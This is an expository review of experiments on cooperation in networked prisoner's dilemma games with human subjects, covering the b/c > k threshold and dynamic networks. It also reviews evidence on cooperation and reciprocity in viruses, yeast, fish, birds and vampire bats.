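In most network experiments, each subject makes a single choice that applies to every neighbour, as in Nowak and May's simulations, whereas subjects in pair experiments respond to one partner at a time. To test whether the network affects cooperation, researchers compare fixed neighbours with a control in which a computer shuffles everyone's position after each round. The theory of network reciprocity predicts more cooperation with fixed neighbours, because shuffling breaks up any cluster of cooperators.

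### Experiments in which the network made no difference

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 biology students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16 on a four-by-four grid. The grid wrapped around at the edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Players earned €0.30 each for mutual cooperation, €0.10 each for mutual defection, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating against a defector. In units of ten cents, this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one unit added to every payoff.

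Subjects in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while those in ten other groups had new neighbours every round. In both treatments, about 70% of subjects cooperated at the start and cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the treatments. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

A grid of 16 leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, therefore placed 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 grid with eight neighbours each, close to Nowak and May's design. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The same people played three stages:

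| Stage | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed neighbours** | 47 | above 50% | low and roughly constant after about 25 rounds |
| **Shuffled neighbours** | 60 | about 20% | about 20% |
| **Fixed neighbours, new positions** | 58 | 32% | about the same as with shuffling |

Fixed neighbours encouraged people to cooperate, but only at first. Grujić and colleagues also simulated players on the same grid who copied their best-scoring neighbour. Cooperation in these simulations ended at either zero or nearly 100%, never near the level they had observed in people.

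The largest of these experiments also tested a network with hubs, which had greatly increased cooperation in simulations. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 high-school students in the Spanish region of Aragon. They placed 625 on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the 169-person experiment.

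Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%, almost identically in the two networks. Students with many neighbours cooperated about as much as the others, although there were too few such students for a precise comparison.

In both of the larger experiments, the shuffled stage came after a stage with fixed neighbours, so subjects had already seen cooperation fail. Traulsen's team avoided this problem by using separate groups for the two treatments. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) also found no significant effect of structure when 24 people at a time played a public goods game on five kinds of network, ranging from separate cliques to a random network.

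### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues found that most of their subjects responded to two things: how many neighbours had just cooperated, and what they themselves had just done. They called this behaviour "moody conditional cooperation". Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, summarised it in two equations based on that experiment. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the player's chance of cooperating in the next round is

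after cooperating: 0.38 + 0.62x

after defecting: 0.15 − 0.10x

A player who has just cooperated has a 38% chance of cooperating again if no neighbour cooperated and a 100% chance if all of them did. A player who has just defected rarely switches back to cooperation, and is less likely to do so among cooperators (5%) than among defectors (15%). Some defectors may be exploiting their cooperative neighbours.

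This behaviour is enough to explain a decline like the one in the experiments. If everyone in a well-mixed population follows the two equations and 60% cooperate at first, cooperation falls to 49%, 38% and 31% in the next three rounds and settles at about 21%.

It would also cancel the effect of the network. In the spatial models, clusters of cooperators grow because players at their edges copy successful neighbours. The two equations do not include payoffs, so the high earnings of clustered cooperators do not affect anyone's next move. The equations also use only the share of neighbours who cooperate, not the number of neighbours a player has.

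Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players, some moody and others who mostly cooperated or mostly defected. Average cooperation was the same on a grid, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population. They then confirmed this prediction in the experiment with 1,229 students. The payoff differences that students saw between cooperating and defecting neighbours did not predict their next choice.

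However, the numbers in the equations describe behaviour at one set of payoffs, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate how people would respond to different payoffs. With a larger benefit, for example, people might return to cooperation more readily. The model therefore explains why these networks failed to help cooperation, but it does not show that every network would fail.

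In the first stage of the 169-person experiment, 125 people were moody conditional cooperators and 41 defected always or most of the time. By the last stage the numbers were 91 and 69, so part of the decline in cooperation came from people who switched to mostly defecting.

### Do people copy successful neighbours?

In Traulsen's experiment, subjects' choices matched the last move of their most successful neighbour about 75% of the time. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, point out that the most successful neighbour was almost always a defector. Anyone who defected for any reason would therefore seem to be copying that neighbour.

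To correct for this, they kept each person's sequence of moves but randomly reassigned their neighbours. The real data contained slightly more apparent copying than the rearranged data. In the 169-person experiment, the same kind of test showed no more copying than chance would produce.

Traulsen and colleagues also found that subjects often switched to a move that none of their neighbours was making. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time. Evolutionary models treat such switches as mutations and usually assume far lower rates. At the observed rates, clusters of cooperators break up almost as soon as they form. When Traulsen and colleagues added random choices at the observed rate to a simulation of copying, the results were nearly the same with fixed and shuffled neighbours.

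The 2012 reanalysis found moody conditional cooperation with both fixed and shuffled neighbours, but in the 169-person experiment the pattern changed when neighbours were shuffled. Grujić's group had taken that change as a sign of direct reciprocity, which serves no purpose when neighbours change every round. It is therefore unclear whether moody conditional cooperation is a response to particular partners or a more general habit.

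### Testing whether b/c must exceed k

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) offered a different explanation for the negative results. In theory, a network favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k, and most earlier experiments had not met this condition.

In one experiment, subjects were arranged on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. After every round, subjects saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs, so they had the information needed to copy successful neighbours.

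The first experiment used a ratio of 6 and two neighbours, with 109 Yale students in 13 sessions of 50 rounds. Positions were fixed in seven sessions and shuffled in six. Cooperation showed no significant trend with fixed neighbours (P = 0.29). With shuffling, the trend was significantly more negative (P = 0.030), and there was less cooperation in the second half of the session (P = 0.039). A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. A stricter test, which treated each session as a single observation, gave a similar second-half result (P = 0.032).

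In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. There were four sessions for each of the nine combinations. Three combinations meet the condition: b/c = 4 or 6 with k = 2, and b/c = 6 with k = 4. Each of these three also had four shuffled sessions. Games lasted 15 rounds, but subjects did not know this in advance.

Where b/c exceeded k, cooperation fell at first and then held steady. Elsewhere it kept falling. The main tests were:

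| Comparison | Result | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in rounds 9–15, b/c above k | No significant change | 0.838 |
| Trend in rounds 9–15, b/c equal to or below k | Decline | 0.028 |
| Last round, b/c above k against all other combinations | More cooperation | 0.002 |
| The same, allowing for b/c itself | More cooperation | 0.047 |
| Last round, b/c above k against b/c equal to k | More cooperation | 0.034 |
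| Last round, fixed against shuffled, b/c above k | More cooperation with fixed neighbours | 0.033 |

The fourth row matters because people might cooperate more when the benefit is larger. The difference remains after allowing for this, but only just. A related test, which compares trends over all 15 rounds, gives stronger support (P = 0.004). Neither analysis controls for the number of neighbours, so part of the result could arise because people generally cooperate more in smaller neighbourhoods. The evidence that fixed networks can promote cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sharp threshold at b/c = k.

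### How much cooperators clustered

Rand and colleagues also measured assortment, p − q, which averaged 0.14 where b/c exceeded k and about zero elsewhere. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the combinations that did not meet this condition, but the difference was not significant in those that did (P = 0.152).

This clustering is much weaker than the theory describes. Without mutation, pair approximation gives an assortment of 1/(k − 1), which is at least one third for these networks. Cooperators earn as much as defectors only if assortment reaches c/b, which is one sixth when b/c is 6 and one quarter when b/c is 4. The observed average falls slightly short of both, and defectors still earned slightly more in the data. Clustering reduced the disadvantage of cooperating, but probably did not make it more profitable than defecting on average.

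### Which earlier experiments met the condition

Some of the earlier games have no single benefit-to-cost ratio, because the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. For these, Rand and colleagues used a general form of the condition,

(R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S) > k.

In the donation game, the left-hand side equals b/c. With payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0 for R, T, P and S, the left-hand side is 17/3, or about 5.67.

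| Experiment | Ratio or equivalent | Neighbours | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | Yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes, approximately |

The Spanish experiment is therefore an important counterexample. A 2007 experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel is another. It had a ratio of 5 and included networks in which each player had four neighbours, but it did not produce stable cooperation either.

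Rand and colleagues reply that the Spanish experiment ran each network only once, so it produced only two independent observations from 1,229 participants. They also suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older subjects. Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell their subjects the payoffs, so they probably had to experiment to work out the game.

Experimentation is a plausible explanation because it raises the b/c ratio needed for cooperation. In Rand's data, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time where b/c exceeded k. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, b/c must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. A ratio of 5.67 is only slightly above the second threshold, so it may have been too low if the students experimented more often. Even without experimentation, the exact formula for regular networks gives a threshold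 of 5.5 for 24 players with four neighbours each, so one of the three successful combinations in the online experiment, with a ratio of 6, was only just above the threshold.

The objection about independent observations is less convincing for the grid. Students at opposite ends of a 25-by-25 grid had little influence on each other, so if clusters could easily sustain themselves, some should have appeared. A single run still cannot show how much results vary between groups of students.

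People may also experiment more when cooperation looks unpromising. In Rand's experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time when b/c did not exceed k, almost three times as often as when it did. Defectors tried cooperation at nearly the same rate in both cases. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) concludes from such patterns that exploration is a form of individual learning, not random noise. If so, exploration depends on the payoffs, and theorists cannot treat it as a fixed mutation rate when they calculate a threshold.

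### Does the rule work for the reason the theory gives?

The theory behind b/c > k assumes weak selection and players who change between unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection by copying their neighbours. Traulsen and colleagues found that payoffs influenced their subjects' choices strongly enough that weak-selection results may not apply. The subjects in these experiments do not fit the model, so something else must explain why its prediction succeeded.

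Rand and colleagues suggest one. A cooperator with k neighbours pays kc and receives b from each neighbour who cooperates. If b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for the cooperator to come out ahead:

| Online experiment | Cost of cooperating | Benefit from one cooperating neighbour | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 6, four neighbours | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Ratio 4, four neighbours | 40 | 40 | 0 |
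| Ratio 2, four neighbours | 40 | 20 | −20 |

People who keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it would therefore be sensitive to the same threshold, even without comparing themselves with others. Rand and colleagues also suggest that people who see their neighbours' payoffs may pay attention to them, and so behave more like the players in the model. Several earlier experiments did not show participants their neighbours' payoffs.

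Direct reciprocity is a more serious alternative explanation, because fixed neighbours play each other repeatedly. Rand and colleagues answer that cooperation declined in the earlier experiments and in their own sessions with lower benefit-to-cost ratios, even though neighbours were fixed there too. Repetition alone therefore does not produce stable cooperation on a network.

This reply does not rule out reciprocity as the cause where cooperation succeeded. In experiments, fixed pairs also cooperate more when the benefit is larger, and groups cooperate less as they grow. Reciprocity should therefore work best when b/c is high and neighbours are few, which is where Rand and colleagues found stable cooperation. Their shuffled control does not separate clustering from reciprocity, because shuffling prevents both.

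The theory behind b/c > k also leaves out how long people expect a game to last. Rand and colleagues recommend varying the length of games on networks, which would help show how much reciprocity contributes to cooperation.

An effect that is well understood in the laboratory might not operate outside it. In their review *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, Perc, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2017) warn that when an experiment recreates a model's incentives, subjects can work out which choices earn them more. A positive result then shows that a mechanism can promote cooperation, but not that it does so in daily life.

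*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* repeated Rand's design with large language models in place of people, and fixed networks did not stabilise their cooperation. *Public goods games on any population structure*, which derives thresholds for group games, cites the results from human players as qualitative support for the expectation that networks with lower thresholds are better for cooperation.

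### When people can choose their neighbours

On a fixed network, a subject who stops cooperating to punish one defector also harms every cooperative neighbour. Cutting the link to the defector instead affects only that person. Experiments that let subjects cut links have produced high cooperation at benefit-to-cost ratios where fixed networks fail to sustain it.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared four conditions at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed, when it was shuffled every round, and when subjects could change their links only occasionally. Cooperation stayed high when subjects could change their links often, with 30% of pairs able to update their link each round. Subjects tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so subjects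 who defected lost future partners.

Letting people change their links more often helps cooperation only up to a point. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) varied the share of pairs that could change their link in each round, testing nine values from 0% to 100% with 1,529 people in 90 sessions. Cooperators paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. About 65% of subjects cooperated at the start, and cooperation held up best when the share was 70%.

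The payoffs help to explain this peak. A link with a defector costs a cooperator 50 points per round, while no link ever costs a defector anything. Defectors therefore keep seeking new links with cooperators, and in this experiment they did not need the other person's consent. What happened depended on how often links could change:

- **At low rates**, people had few links at first and accepted almost any new one, including links with defectors. Cooperators with many defecting neighbours then tended to start defecting themselves.
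- **At rates of 70–90%**, cooperators cut links with defectors faster than defectors could form new ones.
- **At 100%**, defectors reattached themselves faster than cooperators could get rid of them, and some cooperators gave up.

Cooperation declined in Shirado's sessions when the rewiring rate was 30%, although it had stayed high at that rate in the 2011 experiment, which used the same benefit-to-cost ratio. The best rate therefore seems to depend on other details of the design. Shirado and colleagues consider the existence of a peak more important than its location, and they expect that requiring both people to agree to a new link could change the results.

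People also respond differently to their neighbours when links can change. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that on changeable networks, whether people switched to cooperation did not depend on their neighbours' behaviour. They suggest that defectors start cooperating to attract new partners, even if their current neighbours all defect. Perc and colleagues consider this the main reason changeable networks promote cooperation, more important than cooperators' willingness to persist among defectors. Defection remained contagious on these networks, probably because cooperators still retaliated.

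Letting people move away from defectors promotes cooperation less than letting them cut links with defectors. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let subjects move around a partly empty grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed, but within a few rounds the people at their edges grew tired of being exploited and stopped cooperating.

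## Experiments and observations on microbes and animals

Viruses and yeast reproduce so quickly that researchers can follow selection over many generations within weeks. Animals usually reproduce too slowly for this, so most studies of them test whether individuals help those that have helped them.

### A prisoner's dilemma between viruses

Paul Turner and Lin Chao studied φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several enter the same cell, they share the proteins needed to make new viruses. A virus that makes more of these proteins is in effect a cooperator, and one that makes fewer but takes a larger share is a defector.

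The review *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* describes how researchers first let the virus evolve for 250 generations under two conditions. Three populations grew with five viruses per bacterium, so most viruses shared a cell. Three others grew with one virus per 500 bacteria, so nearly every virus had a cell to itself. The crowded populations gained an advantage in shared cells, but their overall fitness eventually declined.

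In 1999 Turner and Chao estimated the payoffs between one virus from a crowded population and its ancestor. These are the fitnesses of the virus choosing the row, with the ancestor's fitness among its own kind set to 1:

| | Sharing with ancestor | Sharing with evolved virus |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor (cooperator)** | R = 1 | S = 0.65 |
| **Evolved virus (defector)** | T = 1.99 | P = 0.83 |

To obtain these values, they mixed the two types at five starting frequencies and compared their growth. When the evolved virus is very rare, both types share cells almost entirely with ancestors, so the evolved virus's fitness relative to the ancestor is T/R, measured at 1.99. When it is very common, its relative fitness is P/S, measured at 1.28. They also let the two types infect separate cells before mixing them. The evolved virus then had 83% of the ancestor's fitness, which gives P, and S follows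 from the ratio P/S.

The evolved virus did better than its ancestor at every frequency. The estimates imply that if the ancestor starts as 90% of the viruses, its share drops to about 82% in one round of infection.

Unlike in the standard repeated game, the average of T and S here, 1.32, is greater than R, so a mixed pair produces more in total than two cooperators. If pairs formed at random, average fitness would first rise by up to 13% and then fall to 17% below its starting level. The crowded populations did gain fitness before losing it, although other adaptations could also explain the early rise.

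The uncrowded populations did not lose fitness in this way. A virus that has a cell to itself shares proteins only with its own copies, so assortment is almost perfect. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, Turner and Chao let the ancestor evolve under strictly clonal conditions to test whether this would change the payoffs, and reported an escape from the dilemma.

The two-player table is a simplification, since a crowded cell contained about five viruses on average. *Collective action in an RNA virus* therefore reanalysed the data with a model of collective action instead of pairwise choices to cooperate or defect.

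### Yeast in a snowdrift game

Yeast cells digest sucrose with invertase, an enzyme that works outside the cell membrane. Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden showed in 2009 that about 99% of the resulting sugar diffuses away to where other cells can use it. They grew normal yeast together with a mutant that makes no invertase and so saves the resources needed to produce it.

The mutants spread when rare, as defectors do in a prisoner's dilemma. But cooperators also spread when rare, so the two types coexisted in well-mixed culture. Gore and colleagues concluded that the interaction was a snowdrift game, in which the better choice is the opposite of what others do.

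Cooperators and defectors each grow faster than the other type when they are rare, because extra sugar matters most to a starving cell. Suppose that growth is proportional to the sugar supply raised to the power 0.15, and that making invertase reduces growth by 2.5% of the maximum. A lone cooperator keeps 1% of the sugar it releases, which is enough for about half of maximum growth, while the defectors around it get almost none. A lone defector among cooperators gets 99% of the full supply and grows at 99.8% of the maximum rate, compared with 97.5% for the cooperators.

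*Games microbes play*, a summary of this research, adds that normal yeast stops making invertase when glucose is plentiful. It therefore cooperates only when competing with defectors, which is the best strategy in a snowdrift game. The summary also reports that spatial structure always helped cooperation in this system, unlike in Hauert and Doebeli's simulations.

Evolution can also change the game. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, yeast cooperators became more common over about 200 generations by keeping more of the sugar for themselves.

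### Cooperators at the edge of a growing colony

In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) had to remove the advantage that cooperators gain from being rare in order to study a prisoner's dilemma. They used a richer medium, in which defectors could grow slowly on their own, and made the defectors resistant to cycloheximide, a drug that slows yeast growth. Raising the dose increased the disadvantage of being a cooperator without affecting defectors.

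Pure cooperator colonies grew faster than pure defector colonies, but in shaken liquid, cooperators lost to defectors at every starting frequency and all four drug levels. If the two types could coexist at all, cooperators would make up less than 1% of the population. Van Dyken and colleagues inferred from these results that the interaction was a prisoner's dilemma, but did not estimate the four payoffs separately.

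They then placed drops of mixed yeast on agar, where a colony can grow only outwards into empty space. The share of cooperators first fell about as fast as in liquid, then rose as the colony expanded. After seven days, their share was low near the centre and higher towards the edge. Cooperators also increased from starting shares of 10% and even 1%, over a range of drug levels. When the yeast grew on glucose, which makes invertase unnecessary, the share of drug-treated cooperators fell from its starting value of 90%.

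Van Dyken and colleagues explain the rise in two steps:

1. Only a few cells at the edge found each new part of the colony. By chance, some parts come to contain only cooperators and others only defectors, and these grow outwards as separate sectors.
2. Cooperator sectors advance faster and spread sideways into the space ahead of defector sectors.

In their model, a front advances at a speed proportional to the square root of its growth rate, which is 1 + b − c in a cooperator sector and 1 in a defector sector. With the values in their simulations, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, cooperators advance about 18% faster than defectors. Defectors can invade a cooperator sector from behind, but at about a quarter of the speed of the cooperators' front.

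Simulations suggested that competition between neighbouring sectors is essential. When a population could expand only along a line, cooperators were never more likely to take over the front than their starting share would predict. In two dimensions they were much more likely to do so.

In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) studied yeast populations linked by migration. Cooperators became more common at the front of the expansion and could outrun an invading wave of defectors. Korolev (2013) developed the related theory in *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions*, where selection depends on population density as well as on the share of cooperators. Density is lowest at the front, and a mixed population can split into a leading wave of cooperators and a trailing wave of defectors. A single table of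 four payoffs cannot describe a game that depends on density, so the Datta experiment is less direct evidence about the prisoner's dilemma than Van Dyken's.

The advantage lasts only while a population expands, and it requires offspring to stay close to their parents. Repeated expansion could make it last longer. *Microbial expansion-collision dynamics promote cooperation and coexistence on surfaces* (Xu and Van Dyken, 2017) reports that when colonies repeatedly grew until they collided, cooperators coexisted with defectors or became dominant. Without these cycles, defectors dominated. The long-run share of cooperators depended on how much cooperating reduced a cell's fitness and on the distance between founding cells.

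In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) compared normal *E. coli* with a cheating mutant and found that tiny artificial habitats stabilised the two strains' coexistence. In well-mixed flasks, the game between them changed markedly over time and only eventually became a prisoner's dilemma.

### Sticklebacks and tit-for-tat

Small fish sometimes leave their shoal to inspect a nearby predator. Dugatkin and Alfieri describe inspection by two fish as a game in which each gains a benefit B if at least one of them approaches. The cost C falls on a lone inspector or is split between two:

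| | Other fish inspects | Other fish stays back |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | B − C/2 | B − C |
| **Stay back** | B | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if C is greater than B but less than 2B. With B = 3 and C = 4, for example, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. If C is 2 instead, a lone inspector gains 1 point, so the game becomes a snowdrift.

In 1987 Manfred Milinski tested single sticklebacks with mirrors in place of partners. As a fish approached a live predator, its reflection in one mirror kept pace with it, like a cooperating partner. In another mirror, set at an angle, the reflection fell behind, like a defector. Milinski concluded that the fish's responses fitted tit-for-tat (TFT), and Lee Dugatkin obtained similar results with guppies the following year.

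Critics proposed a simpler explanation, that the fish preferred to stay close to a companion. Such a fish would also swim further towards a predator when its reflection keeps up. The mirrors make this explanation hard to separate from tit for tat (TFT), because a reflection moves only when the fish does, so the experimenter cannot change the partner's behaviour independently. Milinski replied in 1990 that no alternative to TFT explained the results. Sticklebacks in groups of four also repeatedly inspected predators with preferred partners. Direct reciprocity would require this, but the fish might simply prefer certain companions.

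The payoffs of predator inspection were also uncertain. In 1995 Jean-Guy Godin and Scott Davis reported that predators were less likely to attack guppies that approached them. If inspection protects the inspector, the cost of cooperating, C, may be too low for a prisoner's dilemma.

### Blue jays with known payoffs

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by rewarding animals with food. Stevens and Stephens (2004) report that in a 1995 experiment, blue jays did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but readily did so in a game that offered no temptation to defect.

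Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether impatience was the obstacle to cooperation. In each of eight pairs of jays, one bird chose freely by hopping to one of two perches, and the other, the "stooge", followed signals that made it play either TFT or always defect (ALLD). The free bird received 6, 4, 2 or 0 food pellets for T, R, P and S. This is a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, plus two pellets per round.

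At these payoffs, cooperating with TFT is worthwhile only if the next round counts for more than half as much as the present one. Earlier experiments suggested that a delay of one second can reduce the value of food to an animal by up to half. In half of the treatments, Stephens and colleagues therefore held the pellets in a transparent box and released them after every fourth round. Starting from mutual cooperation, a jay that cooperated for four more rounds against TFT collected 16 pellets, while one that defected in all four collected 12.

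Each bird began with payoffs that encouraged cooperation, then played 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under each condition:

| | Stooge plays TFT | Stooge plays ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **Food after every fourth round** | High, stable cooperation | Declined towards zero |
| **Food after every round** | Declined in five of eight birds | Declined towards zero |

Cooperation therefore needed both a partner that reciprocated and less reason to be impatient. The jays were far more forgiving than TFT, cooperating about half the time after the stooge had exploited them.

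The experiment shows that jays can learn to cooperate with a reciprocating partner, but not that two jays would cooperate if both could choose freely. The stooge had no choice and always received two pellets. Bautista and Martín, however, found no cooperation among coal tits, even in a weak version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Food sharing among vampire bats

Common vampire bats feed only on blood, and a bat that finds no meal may starve unless a roost-mate regurgitates blood for it. Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity for reciprocation. Other researchers later suggested that kin selection alone could explain the behaviour. They suggested that bats might feed non-relatives because they mistake them for kin, help everyone in the group, or give in to harassment.

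Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tested whether kinship, reciprocity or harassment best explained food sharing in a captive colony of related and unrelated bats that were equally familiar with one another. Over two years they withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, and recorded who fed them. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship. How much food one bat gave another depended far more on how much it had received from that bat than on relatedness. Donors also started more of the exchanges than recipients did, which is inconsistent with recipients harassing donors into sharing.

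A correlation between giving and receiving could still come from a third factor, such as two bats spending more time together. Carter and Wilkinson acknowledged in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that a conclusive test would have to show how bats respond when a partner fails to reciprocate.

In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015), Carter and Wilkinson repeatedly fasted 14 females and sometimes kept their usual donors from feeding them, by removing those donors or fasting them too. Females received less food when a past donor was unavailable, so other bats did not fully make up the loss. However, females that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors and received more food. Helping non-relatives may work like insurance against losing a close relative. But the donors were unable to help rather than unwilling,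 so the experiment did not show whether bats stop feeding cheaters.

Trust between strangers seems to build gradually. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) introduced unfamiliar females to each other. The bats groomed one another increasingly often before any of them shared food, and few pairs went on to share food. Most models of the repeated game allow only full cooperation or none, so players can't start with a form of help that demands little of the helper, as the bats did with grooming.

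### Role swapping among starlings

Superb starlings in East Africa live in flocks of relatives and immigrants, where some birds breed and others help at their nests. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses observations of nine flocks over 40 breeding seasons from 2002 to 2021. According to ScienceBlog, the data include more than 12,000 helping events by 563 helpers at 410 nests.

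The birds helped relatives preferentially, as kin selection predicts, but they often helped non-relatives even when they could have helped kin. Some pairs, both related and unrelated, also swapped roles over their lifetimes, so that a bird that had helped at another's nest later received help from it. A study of a few years would have missed most of these exchanges.

According to Smithsonian magazine, Dustin Rubenstein told ScienceAlert that this was the first real evidence of reciprocity in a cooperatively breeding bird. The long record makes coincidence less likely, but no one manipulated which birds helped. Columbia University's announcement, *New Study Shows That Birds Form Bonds* (Shea, 2025), makes a stronger claim, describing the starlings as helping with the expectation that the favour will be returned. Observations of who helped whom cannot establish what a bird expects, or whether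 it would stop helping a partner that never helped in return.

### How common is reciprocity among animals?

Tim Clutton-Brock, a zoologist, argued in 2009 that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare. *Game theory in biology* describes a growing tendency to consider other explanations, which include:

- **Mutualism:** Each animal gains immediately from cooperating, whatever the other does later.
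- **Pseudo-reciprocity:** Helping another animal puts it in a position to do something for its own benefit that also benefits the helper.
- **Coercion:** An animal helps because refusing would bring harassment or punishment.

Mobbing, in which birds gather to drive away a predator, illustrates the difficulty. Field experiments on pied flycatchers suggested that neighbours help those that helped them before. But a parent with a nest nearby has good reason to start mobbing alone, and birds that join a large mob face less danger and are more likely to succeed. Birds of other species often join, and reciprocity between species would require them to keep track of surprisingly complicated relationships.

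Stevens and Hauser (2004) similarly criticized studies of fish, bats and primates, arguing that the costs and benefits were ambiguous and that reciprocal acts between non-relatives were rare. The blue jay experiment met the first objection, but the jays cooperated only under special conditions and did not use a strategy like TFT.

Defenders reply that sceptics have defined reciprocity too narrowly. In *The reciprocity controversy*, an essay reprinted in a doctoral thesis, Carter (2015) argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because researchers came to equate it with tit-for-tat. An animal can adjust its help to a partner's past behaviour without repaying each favour immediately. The review *Reciprocity* reports that field observations of vampire bats agree with controlled experiments in captivity.

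Differences in need can also make reciprocity harder to see. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats, which exchange food with unrelated partners, give more help to a hungry partner and seem to detect hunger by smell. A rat that refuses to feed a well-fed partner may look like a defector, even though the partner would gain little from the food.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as reciprocity. There is good evidence that some unrelated animals exchange help over long periods, but much less evidence that they follow strict rules like TFT. The later studies of bats and starlings weaken the claim that kinship explains all helping, but they do not show how common such exchanges are across species.

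### Unknown payoffs in nature

Even clear evidence of reciprocity would not show that animals face a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers would also need to know how each combination of moves affects survival and reproduction, including combinations that rarely occur. Stephens and colleagues note that field studies usually cannot confirm that these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

How much a vampire bat loses by donating food depends on how well it has fed, and how much the recipient gains depends on how close it is to starving. A starling that helps may gain benefits that do not depend on later repayment, such as a larger flock. If those benefits exceed what it loses by helping, it does better by helping than by refusing, and there is no dilemma. Food rewards in a laboratory avoid some of these problems, but food pellets are not equivalent to offspring, and the jays' behaviour shows that the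 pellets' value depends on when they arrive.

Microbes allow better measurements, but the conditions are artificial. Van Dyken's team had to alter both the yeast and its food to produce a prisoner's dilemma. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all made invertase. Defectors like those in these experiments may therefore be rare or absent in the wild, and differences in how much invertase strains make may simply reflect how much sucrose is available.
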